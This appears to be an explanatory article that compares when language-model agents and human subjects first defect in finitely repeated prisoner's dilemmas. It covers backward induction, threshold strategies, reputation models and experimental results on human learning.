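# When language-model agents defect in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, compared with people

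## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the question of timing

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both betray than if neither does. In the repeated version, the same two players play many rounds and can respond to what happened in earlier ones. If they know in advance which round will be the last, self-interested players should betray from the start, according to a standard argument in game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose). People instead tend to cooperate until near the end and then betray.

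Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also play the game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) describes companies that already use them as agents to negotiate contracts, buy supplies and settle disputes. Most of the published numbers measure how often such an agent betrays a partner, which is different from how early it does so.

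### One round

Both players choose at the same moment, without knowing the other's choice, either to cooperate or to defect (the usual word for betraying). Most studies of language models use these payoffs or something close to them, with the first number in each cell going to the player on the left:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
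| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more in both cases, so it "dominates" cooperation, and two players who follow this reasoning end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a player needs to know only their own payoffs to see that defecting is better. They don't need to consider how the other player thinks.

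The repeated game also requires that players earn less by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. With these payoffs, players who take turns alternately earn 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 a round, which is less than the 3 they would each earn by cooperating. If the payoff for defecting alone were 7, taking turns would average 3.5, and a defection in round 1 might be the first step towards an arrangement that both players prefer to steady cooperation. Under the condition, an early defection cannot lead to anything better for both.

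Payoffs differ between experiments, which complicates comparisons between models and people. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, put different games on one scale by setting mutual defection to 0 and mutual cooperation to 1. Two numbers then describe any game, the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator and the loss from cooperating with a defector. In the table above, the gain is 1 and the loss is 0.5. In their experiment with people, the milder payoffs had a gain of 1 and a loss of 1.42, and the harsher ones a gain of 3 and a loss of 2.83. So if a model cooperates for longer in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game than those subjects did, the reason may simply be that its payoffs make cooperation easier.

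### What repetition adds

A match is a full sequence of rounds against the same partner, and a player's score is the sum of their points over those rounds. Repetition lets each player punish defection. For example, a partner who follows grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects for the rest of the match. A player who defects against this partner gains 2 points in that round (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3), so a single later round cancels the gain.

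The incentive to cooperate depends on whether another round will follow, and experimenters handle this in two main ways. In matches of known length, they tell players beforehand which round is the last. In other matches, they state a continuation probability, which is the chance that another round follows the current one.

When both players know how many rounds the game will last, neither can be punished for defecting in the last round, so players who want only points defect there. Both can foresee this, so they also defect in the second-to-last round, because cooperating then can't secure cooperation in the last. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both players defect throughout. Game theorists call this argument "backward induction".

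If another round is always possible, there is no known last round from which that argument can start. Against grim trigger, with a probability *p* of another round, a player who defects gains 2 immediately and gives up an expected 2*p*/(1 − *p*) later. Cooperation yields at least as much whenever *p* is one half or more. Experiments on models usually set *p* far higher. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, ran some matches with a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round, for an average of 20 rounds, and others with a fixed 50 rounds. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, told their models that another round would follow with 99 per cent probability, which corresponds to an average of 100 rounds. With continuation probabilities this high, self-interest can explain steady cooperation, and steady defection isn't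 necessarily the logical choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Gregory Kavka and John Carroll that backward induction works as long as both players know an upper limit on the number of rounds, even if they don't know the exact number. If a match cannot go past round 15, players know that round 15 would be the last if they reached it, and they can reason backward from there.

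Players' knowledge of when a match will end also matters more than its actual length. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) wrongly described matches of random length with an upper limit that the players knew. Every match actually ran for exactly 15 rounds, and the models saw the current round number but nothing about when the match would end. They cooperated at rates of 89 to 95 per cent through round 15. This would have departed sharply from theory if they had known that round 15 was the last. Because they didn't, the corrected paper treats their cooperation as behaviour that the theory of open-ended games allows.

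### The experiment of 1950

The puzzle began in January 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. The payoffs were small and unequal. When both players cooperated, one earned half a cent and the other a full cent.

Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, compares the players' earnings with the theoretical predictions. If both players had always defected, the disadvantaged player would have earned nothing and the other 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar, respectively. They actually earned 40 and 65 cents, far from both predictions.

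*The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, a Stanford student page drawing on William Poundstone's book about the dilemma, follows the match round by round. The disadvantaged player cooperated 68 times and the other 78 times. Steady cooperation took about ten rounds to appear, and the disadvantaged player kept interrupting it, apparently out of annoyance at the unequal split. Both players cooperated from round 83 to round 98. The disadvantaged player defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100. Their written comments show that both had anticipated the end of the match, and that the disadvantaged player worried about defecting before the other player did.

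Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the idea that people play equilibrium strategies. John Nash, who had devised the equilibrium concept, disagreed, and Flood printed his reply in *Some Experimental Games* (1958). Nash objected that the hundred rounds formed one long game rather than a hundred separate tests. He accepted that constant defection was the only strict equilibrium of that game, but thought a hundred rounds were too many for anyone to reason back through. He therefore expected players to behave roughly as they would if the end were unknown, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". This describes rounds 99 and 100 fairly well, but one pair of players is limited evidence.

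### Measuring when defection begins

The first-defection round is the first round in which a player defects. If a player never defects, Embrey and colleagues record the number of rounds plus one, so a player who cooperates throughout a ten-round match scores 11.

This is not the cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which a player cooperates. Here are two invented players in a ten-round match, with C for cooperation and D for defection:

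| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| **Ben** | C | D | C | C | C | D | C | C | D | C |

Anna and Ben both cooperate in seven rounds out of ten, but Anna first defects in round 8 and Ben in round 2. Anna seems to have thought about the end of the match. Her choices fit a threshold strategy, which means cooperating until a chosen round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and defecting from then on. Ben might be testing his partner, retaliating, or choosing partly at random, and he cooperates in the last round, where theory most strongly predicts defection.

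Averaging over many players loses still more information. A group could have a cooperation rate of 90 per cent in every one of ten rounds because one player in ten always defects and the rest never do, or because every player has an independent one-in-ten chance of defecting in each round. A graph of cooperation by round would look identical in both cases. But if players who never defect are counted as first defecting in round 11, the average first-defection round is 10 in the first case and about 6.9 in the second, where only 35 per cent of players get through the match without defecting.

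The measures can also move in opposite directions in real data. In one eight-round treatment that Embrey and colleagues ran, average cooperation fell from 36 to 33 per cent between the first match and the thirtieth, while the average round of first defection moved slightly later, from 2.7 to 3.0.

The first-defection round has weaknesses of its own. It takes no account of who started the trouble. A grim-trigger player whose partner defects in round 3 will score 4 without having planned any betrayal. It is also blind to recovery: in the 1950 match defections came within the first ten rounds or so, and a bare first-defection figure would miss the sixteen rounds of mutual cooperation before the break in round 99. For that break the useful term is endgame defection, meaning defection in the last round or rounds of a match that was cooperative until then. (The 1950 match fits only loosely, given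 its quarrelsome middle.)

Research on language models mostly reports cooperation rates. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), for instance, uses per-round cooperation as its main measure. Affonso computes overall cooperation, retaliation and forgiveness for each match and plots cooperation round by round. Such plots show whether cooperation collapses at the end, but not when any single player first defects.

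### How a language model plays

A language model takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and writes a continuation. To make it a player, researchers write a prompt that gives the rules and the history of the match so far, then asks for a choice. A separate program finds the choice in the model's answer, works out the points from both players' choices, adds the result to the history and sends the next prompt. In this arrangement the model keeps no memory between rounds, so its only record of earlier rounds is the history in the prompt.

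In Affonso's experiment, a model about to play round 7 of 10 saw the payoffs in plain words, the total number of rounds, and both players' earlier choices. The options had neutral letters such as J and F, which changed from match to match, so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" could not influence the answer. Singh and colleagues instead named the game in the prompt and asked the model to choose "cooperate" or "defect". They tried several wordings and kept the one that gave the most consistent play. Neutral letters seem safer, although a model trained on thousands of pages about the prisoner's dilemma may well recognise the numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0 even so.

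The partner can be a copy of the same model, a different model, a person, or a fixed program such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the other side's last move. How to interpret a first defection depends on the partner. A model that defects against a program that always cooperates is acting on its own initiative, but one that defects from round 2 onwards against a program that always defects may only be defending itself. When two copies play each other, a change to the model changes both players, as Liu and colleagues point out about their own design.

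Experiments on models differ from those on people in two ways. Economists pay their human subjects according to how they play, a practice Roth traces back to criticism of purely hypothetical choices in the 1940s. A model earns nothing, so any tendency to seek points has to come from its training or the prompt. Liu and colleagues, for example, gave their models the goal of maximising long-run points. People also play match after match and learn from them, whereas a model starts each match afresh unless its prompt includes the earlier ones.

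The models come in several kinds. A base model is trained only to predict text, using a very large collection of writing. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow instructions and give the answers people prefer, and it replies without long written reasoning. A reasoning model is trained to write out extended reasoning before it answers. Affonso tested three reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, alongside standard models, and allowed the reasoning models answers up to four times as long. These distinctions can be less clear in experiments, because researchers can ask any model to give its reasons. Liu and colleagues had every model, including base models, write a rationale before choosing.

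Alignment training is any training after the base stage that is meant to make a model behave as its developers want. It can use example answers, human preferences, rewards or written principles. For seven families of models, Liu and colleagues compared the base version with a version trained on example answers and a later one trained on preferences or rewards. This comes much closer to isolating the effect of training than comparing different companies' products does.

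There are three questions to answer. Do language-model agents defect earlier than people when both know the length of the match and the payoffs are similar? If some do, is it because they reason about how to earn points in the game (instrumental rationality, or choosing whatever best serves one's goals), or would the same model defect just as early without that reasoning? And does alignment training change the round in which a model first defects, or only how often it cooperates?

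## When a player who wants only points should defect

The best round to defect depends on what a player believes about the partner as well as on how well the player reasons. With the usual payoffs, a player who wants only points may do best by defecting in round 1, round 9 or round 10. So a language model that defects early in a match of known length has not necessarily reasoned better than a person who defects late, though it may seem so if backward induction is taken as the rational way to play.

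### Backward induction, one round at a time

In a ten-round match with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who wants only points defects in round 10 because no round follows it. To make this choice, the player needs to know only the payoffs and the round number.

Cooperating in round 9 could help a player only by making the partner more likely to cooperate in round 10. A player who is sure that the partner also wants only points, and can work out that defecting is best in round 10, expects the partner to defect then regardless, and so defects in round 9 too. To defect in round 8 for the same reason, the player must be sure that the partner will defect in round 9 regardless. The partner will do that only if sure that the player will defect in round 10, so the player must be sure that the partner is sure of this. Each earlier round adds another layer of certainty, so defecting in round 1 requires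 nine layers.

If every layer holds, both players defect ten times and earn 10 points each. Steady cooperation would have earned them 30 each. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could earn more by changing only their own. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, note that every Nash equilibrium of this game leads to defection in every round, and call the result "disturbing" given how people play.

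### What the argument takes for granted

The argument has three main premises: each player cares only about their own points, both know which round is the last, and each is sure that the other is rational and that the other is equally sure about them.

Suppose a player values each of the partner's points at a fraction *w* of one of their own. In round 10, the last round, cooperating with a partner who cooperates is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5, so a player with a *w* above two thirds will cooperate even then. Such a player can still be instrumentally rational, because the goal need not be their own points. Cooperation in the last round therefore suggests that a player has a goal other than their own points or has made a mistake, but cooperation in round 5 need not suggest either.

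The premise about the last round requires both players to know the length of the match, to know that the other knows it, and so on without end, which game theorists call common knowledge. Neyman's *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the length makes cooperation possible in equilibrium. If a prompt states the number of rounds to a model but not that its partner also knows it, the premise may not hold.

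The argument also assumes that thinking takes no time. In *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mor and Rosenschein replaced the fixed number of rounds with a fixed amount of time and made every comparison take one tick of the clock. A grim-trigger player needs one comparison a round, to check whether the partner cooperated. A player who wants to defect only at the end also has to check a counter, which takes an extra tick, and the partner punishes the delay as if it were a defection. Steady cooperation then becomes an equilibrium. Experiments on language models rarely work this way, since the program that runs the match normally waits for each answer and a longer calculation doesn't lower the model's score.

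Another objection is that the two players' choices may not be independent. The page *prisoners dilemma* on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, describes Douglas Hofstadter's idea of "superrationality". He observed that two rational players with the same problem must reach the same conclusion, so each should take this into account when choosing. On that view, cooperation can be rational even in a single round. Standard game theory assumes that a player's choice has no bearing on the partner's. That assumption seems safe for two strangers in a laboratory, but less obviously so for two copies of one model given almost identical prompts.

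The layers of certainty are the hardest part to defend. If two players have cooperated for eight rounds, contrary to backward induction, each must still be certain in round 9 that the other reasons by backward induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this assumption as even more unrealistic than the initial certainty. It also reports a stronger objection, that the premises may be self-defeating. A player who cooperates at the start may cause the partner to doubt that player's rationality, and this doubt can make cooperation worthwhile for both. The player who ignored the argument would then earn more than one who followed it.

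### The best reply to a late defector

Once a player is unsure about the partner, the useful question is what to do against the strategies that the partner might be using. Suppose that the partner follows a threshold strategy and plans to defect first in round 10. The player's score depends on when they plan to defect:

| Player's first defection | Points over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Round 1 | 14 |
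| Round 5 | 22 |
| Round 8 | 28 |
| Round 9 | 30 |
| Round 10 | 28 |
| Never before the partner | 27 |

A player who defects in round 9 gets eight payoffs of 3, then a 5 and a 1, for a total of 30. A player who waits until round 10 gets nine payoffs of 3 and a 1, for a total of 28. A player who defects in round 1 gets one 5 and nine payoffs of 1, for a total of 14, which is less than half the total from defecting in round 9.

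The best plan is to defect one round before the partner would. Embrey and colleagues point out that this holds for threshold strategies generally and is the building block of backward induction. If the partner expects a defection in round 9, the partner should defect in round 8, the player should then defect in round 7, and so on back to round 1. Each step makes sense for the player taking it, but when both players have moved one round earlier, each has lost 2 points.

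A player can be sure of the best round to defect in only if they know when the partner will first defect. Suppose that some possible partners will first defect in round 10 and the others in round 5. A player who plans to defect in round 9 earns 30 points against the late defectors and 17 against the early ones. A player who plans to defect in round 4 earns 20 against both. Waiting until round 9 is the better plan unless more than about 77 per cent of partners are early defectors, because trusting for too long loses a few points once, while defecting too soon loses 2 points for every round of cooperation that would have followed.

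### How much trust is enough

How likely must a cooperative partner be before cooperation is worth trying? Embrey and colleagues answer with a calculation that they adapted from research on matches without a fixed end. It considers only two strategies, grim trigger and always defecting. Over ten rounds the player's points are:

| | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
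| **Player uses grim trigger** | 30 | 9 |
| **Player always defects** | 14 | 10 |

Let *p* be the probability that the partner uses grim trigger. Grim trigger then earns the player 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) on average, and always defecting earns 14*p* + 10(1 − *p*). The two are equal when 16*p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1/17, or about 6 per cent. A player who thinks *p* is higher than this should start by cooperating.

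The general formula uses the rescaled payoffs introduced earlier, with mutual defection worth 0 and mutual cooperation worth 1. Write *T* for the payoff from defecting alone, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating alone. The extra gain from defecting on a cooperator is *g* = (*T* − *P*)/(*R* − *P*) − 1, and the loss from cooperating with a defector is *l* = (*P* − *S*)/(*R* − *P*). Over *H* rounds, grim trigger earns *H* against itself and −*l* against constant defection. Always defecting earns 1 + *g* and 0. Setting the averages equal gives

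*pH* − (1 − *p*)*l* = *p*(1 + *g*), and so *p* = *l* / ((*H* − 1) + *l* − *g*).

In the example, *g* is 1, *l* is 0.5 and *H* is 10, which gives 0.5/8.5, the same 1/17. Economists call this number the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting, because it is the width of the range of beliefs, from zero to *p*, at which always defecting is the better of the two strategies.

With the same payoffs, the break-even belief is 20 per cent in a match of four rounds and about half a per cent in a match of a hundred. Extra rounds add to the rewards of mutual cooperation, while a grim-trigger player who meets a constant defector still loses only one point. A perfect reasoner therefore has more cause to cooperate in a long match than in a short one, so long cooperation in long matches does not prove that players find it hard to reason back through many rounds. Experiments are needed to show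 whether the formula predicts what people do.

Embrey and colleagues note that a player could always improve on plain grim trigger by defecting in the last round. This strengthens the case for cooperating early, because a player who cooperates for nine rounds and then defects earns 32 against a grim-trigger partner, which lowers the break-even belief to 1/19. If the cooperative partners also plan to defect in round 10, the break-even belief is 1/15. All three figures lie between 5 and 7 per cent.

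### Protecting a reputation

The calculation so far treats the partner's strategy as fixed. Kreps and colleagues asked what happens when both players reason about each other. In their main model, one player, Column, thinks there is a small chance that the other, Row, can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise Row wants only points and reasons perfectly.

If Row ever defects when tit-for-tat would have cooperated, Column learns that Row is a points-maximiser. Backward induction then applies, and both defect until the end. While many rounds remain, Row would lose more from this mutual defection than it could gain from a single defection, so it imitates tit-for-tat. Column also has reason to cooperate, since Row may really be a tit-for-tat player, and even a points-maximising Row will imitate one for most of the match.

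The ten-round example shows why constant defection stops being an equilibrium. Suppose Column thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Row plays tit-for-tat, and otherwise expects a points-maximising Row who defects throughout. Column then earns 10.4 points on average by always defecting and 11.1 by playing grim trigger. Column would therefore cooperate in the first round, and a points-maximising Row who foresaw this would want to keep the cooperation going.

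Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt, but not on the length of the match. They also excluded any equilibrium if another would be better for one player and no worse for the other. In the remaining equilibria, nobody defects while more than 1 + (2*a* − 4*b* + 2*δ*)/*δ* rounds are left, where *δ* is the doubt and *a* and *b* are the rescaled payoffs for defecting alone and cooperating alone. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 give *a* = 2 and *b* = −0.5, so a doubt of 10 per cent puts the limit at 63 rounds. This guarantees cooperation for roughly the first 37 rounds of a hundred-round match, but for none of a ten-round match.

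The authors call these bounds loose. In one of their examples, the formula allows defection throughout the last ten rounds, although defection should occur only in the final one. The theorem therefore only weakly supports any precise prediction about ten-round matches, which many experiments use.

The doubt can be indirect. Suppose Column knows that Row is not a tit-for-tat player, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row will still imitate tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column will pretend to be deceived because doing so earns more points. The same holds if Row knows that Column knows, but Column isn't sure that Row knows this. Cooperation can last until near the end as long as it is not common knowledge that Row isn't a tit-for-tat player.

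Doubt about the partner's goals gives weaker support for cooperation. In a second model, each player thinks the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. Cooperating until the last few rounds is then an equilibrium, but only if both players have this doubt, and there are other equilibria without lasting cooperation. Kreps and colleagues say they are looking for the "right kind" of uncertainty. Their result shows that late defection can be fully rational, but not that rational players will defect late. Andreoni and Miller later tested the reputation model directly with experimental subjects in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

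### Accepting nearly the best score

The economist Roy Radner took a different approach in 1986. His players can be certain about each other, but they are content with a score within some small amount of the best available. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) works out what this implies for timing. The table compares two simple plans with the best reply to each partner, again over ten rounds, when every partner uses a threshold strategy.

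| Partner's planned first defection | Best possible score | Cooperate until round 10 | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Round 5 | 20 | 17 | 14 |
| Round 10 | 30 | 28 | 14 |
| Never | 32 | 32 | 14 |

A player who waits until round 10 to defect never falls more than 3 points short of the best score available against that partner, whatever the partner's threshold, while one who always defects can fall 18 short. In a match of a hundred rounds, waiting until the last round still loses at most 3 points, or 0.03 a round, but defecting at once can lose 198. Friedman and Oprea conclude that waiting longer is "nearly dominant" in Radner's setting. A player who doesn't know the partner's threshold could reasonably choose to wait just because the possible loss is so small.

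*Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002) identifies a weakness in this idea. Radner measured the sacrifice from the start of the match. In the paper's example, players give less weight to later points, so an extra point in the last round looks negligible at the start but counts in full once that round arrives. If players judge the gain when they can take it, and won't forgo a full point, only constant defection remains. Mailath and colleagues add that Radner also considered players who look at their average score over the remaining rounds. For those players, cooperation stays nearly optimal until close to the end.

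*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) makes cooperation stable by limiting what a player can plan. Each player follows grim trigger with the same probability at every point in the match, so neither can treat the last round differently. A small lapse is then about equally likely in any round. It gains the player *T* − *R* immediately but leads to an average of (*H* − 1)/2 rounds of punishment, each of which lowers the player's score by *R* − *P*. Grim trigger is stable if (*H* − 1)(*R* − *P*) is at least 2(*T* − *R*). With the usual payoffs, these are 18 and 4 over ten rounds, and the condition holds for any match of three rounds or more. This may describe a player with a fixed habit, but a player who can count rounds could score more by cooperating until the last round and then defecting.

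### Reading beliefs from the round of defection

The best round to defect also varied widely in practice. Embrey and colleagues estimated which strategies would have earned most against the people in their eight-round matches. With the milder payoffs, the best plan was to defect first in round 7 or 8 in the first match, and in round 5 or 6 by the last match. With the harsher payoffs, always defecting was best in both the first and last matches. The formula's break-even belief is about 19 per cent for the milder game and roughly 40 per cent for the harsher one.

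A player who reasons well can still defect too late because of mistaken beliefs about their partner. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) asked people in eight-round matches how likely their partner was to cooperate in each round. Most subjects used strategies that were the best, or close to the best, given their answers. But they slightly overestimated how likely their partner was to cooperate in the last few rounds. For an estimated 80 per cent of them, the best reply to what they believed involved more cooperation than the best reply to how others really played. Someone too pessimistic about their partner could reason just as carefully and defect too early.

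The same difficulty arises with language models. Google's Gemini 3 models cooperated through round 9 and defected in round 10, which Affonso reads as consistent with the reputation model. The same ten choices would also fit one of Radner's easily satisfied players, or a player who expected the partner never to defect first. One way to separate these explanations is to control what the model believes about its partner. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proposes a prompt that gives a model a cooperative strategy and favourable expectations about its partner, to see whether the model can carry out the strategy.

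Without such a control, a defection in round 1 is weak evidence that the model reasoned well. The model may have expected its partner to defect and responded correctly, repeated the textbook answer, or compared the payoffs of a single round and ignored the other nine. In the ten-round example, immediate defection has the highest expected score only if the model puts the chance of a conditionally cooperative partner below about 6 per cent.

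## When people defect

People who know how long a match will last usually stop cooperating either in the first round or in the last few. As they gain experience, they defect less often in the first round of long matches, but defections near the end come earlier, so the average round of first defection can become earlier or later. This explains most of the difference between two well-known experiments that had the same number of rounds and nearly the same payoffs. With experience, people defected earlier in one, from 1986, and later in the other, from 1993.

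### Two experiments with opposite results

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (Selten and Stoecker, 1986), 35 first-year students at the University of Bielefeld played 25 matches of ten rounds each, with a new partner for each match. Each player earned 60 pfennigs for a round of mutual cooperation and 10 for a round of mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector earned 145 and the partner lost 50. On the rescaled payoffs used earlier, the gain is 1.7 and the loss is 1.2.

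The students needed practice before they could cooperate. In match 7, only 7 of the 18 pairs cooperated for at least four rounds in a row and then, once somebody defected, both defected for the rest of the match. In match 13, 16 pairs followed this pattern, and in the last five matches nearly all of them did. Selten and Stoecker treat this as evidence against the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which fully rational players would follow the pattern from their first match.

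From match 13 onwards, the experimenters tracked the round in which each student intended to defect first. A student's choices don't always show this, because a student whose partner defects in round 7 may have planned to wait until round 9. This happened in 198 of 621 cases. The students had to write down their reasons for every choice, which settled 84 of these cases, and the experimenters estimated the other 114 from the students' stated expectations and earlier play. The average intended round fell from 9.2 in match 13 to 7.4 in match 25. The students played in six separate groups, and by the end the group averages differed widely, with 5.5 in one group and 9.0 in another. Three students never intended to defect first, as a matter of principle.

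Selten and Stoecker explained the drift with a learning rule. A student whose partner defected first, or in the same round, may plan to defect one round earlier in the next match. A student who defected first may plan to wait one round longer, since the partner might have gone on cooperating. Only 21 of 585 responses went in a direction the rule excludes. A student only has to remember how the last match ended to follow the rule. People can therefore move towards the prediction of backward induction without doing backward induction, and the same could be true of a language model that sees its earlier matches.

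Andreoni and Miller ran their experiment to test the reputation model. People played 20 matches of ten rounds, with a gain of 1.67 and a loss of 1.33. One group had a 50 per cent chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat, another had a 0.1 per cent chance, and a third faced only other people. A fourth group changed partners after every round, so nobody could build a reputation. People cooperated most when they were most likely to face the computer and least when they changed partners every round, which fits the model. But even the people who changed partners every round still cooperated some of the time throughout the 200 rounds, and Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of people are altruistic.

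Among the 14 people who faced only other people in full matches, the average first-defection round rose from 1.5 in the first match to 5.5 in the last. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, in their *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, suggest that either the payoffs or the way each team measured defection could explain why this conflicts with Selten and Stoecker's 1986 result. The payoffs are so similar that the measurements are the more likely cause. Selten and Stoecker began in match 13 and counted only matches in which cooperation had become established. Andreoni and Miller counted every match from the first, including those in which someone defected in round 1.

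Embrey and colleagues also warn that the students included in the 1986 averages changed from match to match, so some of the decline might reflect who was in the sample. This probably explains little of the decline, because by then the sample included nearly everyone and the average fell in all six groups.

### The earlier experiments measured in one way

Embrey and colleagues obtained the raw data from five earlier experiments, including the 1993 one, which together involved 340 people in 15 sessions. They applied the same measures to all five and compared each group's first match with its last.

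Whether people first defected earlier or later as they played more matches depended on the length of the match. In four-round matches, the average round of first defection fell slightly, from 2.0 to 1.6 with one set of payoffs and from 1.8 to 1.6 with another. In matches of eight or ten rounds, it rose in every case. The largest rise, from 3.2 in the first match to 7.4 in the twentieth, was in Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Alvin Roth's experiment with ten-round matches.

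Cooperation in round 1 also rose in every eight-round and ten-round game, while cooperation in the last round fell in all but one, an experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues in which people played only two matches, too few to learn much. So people who play long matches learn to cooperate more at the start and less at the end. The average cooperation rate combines these changes, so it can rise even while people become quicker to defect near the end.

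The older data could not show why longer matches produced more cooperation, because most of the experiments used a single match length and a single set of payoffs, and few gave people much practice. Embrey and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment.

### Four games, up to thirty matches

Each of 212 students at New York University played one of four games, with either milder or harsher payoffs and either four or eight rounds per match. In all four games, each player earned 51 points a round if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. With the milder payoffs, a lone defector earned 63 and the partner 22. With the harsher payoffs, a lone defector earned 87 and the partner 5. The students knew the number of rounds, could see the results of all their earlier rounds, and were randomly re-paired after each match. One session of each game lasted 20 matches and two lasted 30.

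The table compares the average over matches 1 to 15 with the average over matches 16 to 30.

| Game | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in the last round | Average first-defection round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher payoffs, 4 rounds | 29.1% → 19.5% | 4.1% → 3.2% | 1.5 → 1.3 |
| Milder payoffs, 4 rounds | 49.0% → 45.2% | 10.4% → 3.8% | 1.9 → 1.7 |
| Harsher payoffs, 8 rounds | 49.3% → 57.1% | 7.9% → 4.0% | 2.8 → 3.1 |
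| Milder payoffs, 8 rounds | 79.7% → 88.2% | 9.0% → 3.0% | 5.3 → 5.3 |

Experience changed how people played the milder eight-round game, although the average first-defection round was 5.3 in both halves of the session. Cooperation in round 1 rose to nearly 90 per cent, but the sharp drop in cooperation came sooner, after round 4 or 5 in later matches compared with round 6 in early ones.

The number of matches can also change the conclusion. In the same game, the average cooperation rate was 48 per cent in the first match, 61 per cent in the eighth and 52 per cent in the thirtieth. Friedman and Oprea's subjects played each of their games eight times. If Embrey and colleagues had also stopped after eight matches, they would have missed the later fall in cooperation.

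The payoffs were chosen partly to test a common explanation for cooperation in long matches, that people struggle to reason back through many rounds. The harsher eight-round game and the milder four-round game have the same break-even belief (how likely a conditionally cooperative partner must be before cooperation is worth trying), about 41 per cent. If difficulty in reasoning were the cause, people should have cooperated more in round 1 of the longer game. In the first half of the session, the rates were almost equal, at 49.3 and 49.0 per cent. In the second half they were 57.1 and 45.2 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only three sessions of each game, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

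The older data also support this. Once Embrey and colleagues accounted for the break-even belief, match length had little further effect on cooperation in round 1. People seem to cooperate in long matches largely because they have more to gain from it. A language model that cooperates for longer in longer matches may be responding to the same incentive, so its cooperation is poor evidence that it cannot reason backward.

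### Why the average can rise while cooperation ends sooner

Embrey and colleagues explain the mixed results by distinguishing two kinds of learning. People first learn to play threshold strategies, which removes stray defections from the early rounds. Many then lower their thresholds to defect just before their partners do.

They give the example of a player who always intends to cooperate through round 4 and defect from round 5. At first she carries out her plan only 60 per cent of the time, and later she always does. The calculation below assumes an eight-round match, independent errors in each round, and a partner who never defects first. The last column shows what happens if she then plans to defect from round 4 instead.

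| | Threshold 5, correct 60% of the time | Threshold 5, always correct | Threshold 4, always correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in round 1 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Average first-defection round | 2.4 | 5 | 4 |
| Average last cooperative round | 6.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Cooperation rate over the match | 45% | 50% | 38% |

At first she has a 40 per cent chance of defecting by mistake in each of the four rounds in which she means to cooperate. The chance that her first defection comes in round 2 is therefore 24 per cent, and she gets through all four rounds without defecting only 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). On average she first defects in round 2.4, long before she means to. She also cooperates by mistake in some of the later rounds, so her last cooperative round is 6.5 on average.

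When the mistakes stop, her first defection comes 2.6 rounds later and her last cooperation 2.5 rounds earlier, although her plan hasn't changed. If she then lowers her threshold to round 4, she becomes less cooperative in the sense relevant to backward induction, but her average first defection still comes later than it did at the start, in round 4 instead of 2.4. A researcher who compared only that average between her first and last matches would conclude that she had learned to trust for longer.

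The real data show both kinds of learning. Between the first match and the last, the share of players whose choices exactly fitted a threshold strategy rose from 57 to 89 per cent in the milder eight-round game and from 29 to 79 per cent in Andreoni and Miller's data. In the milder eight-round game, the average last cooperative round also fell towards the round before the first defection, as it must if people are settling on thresholds.

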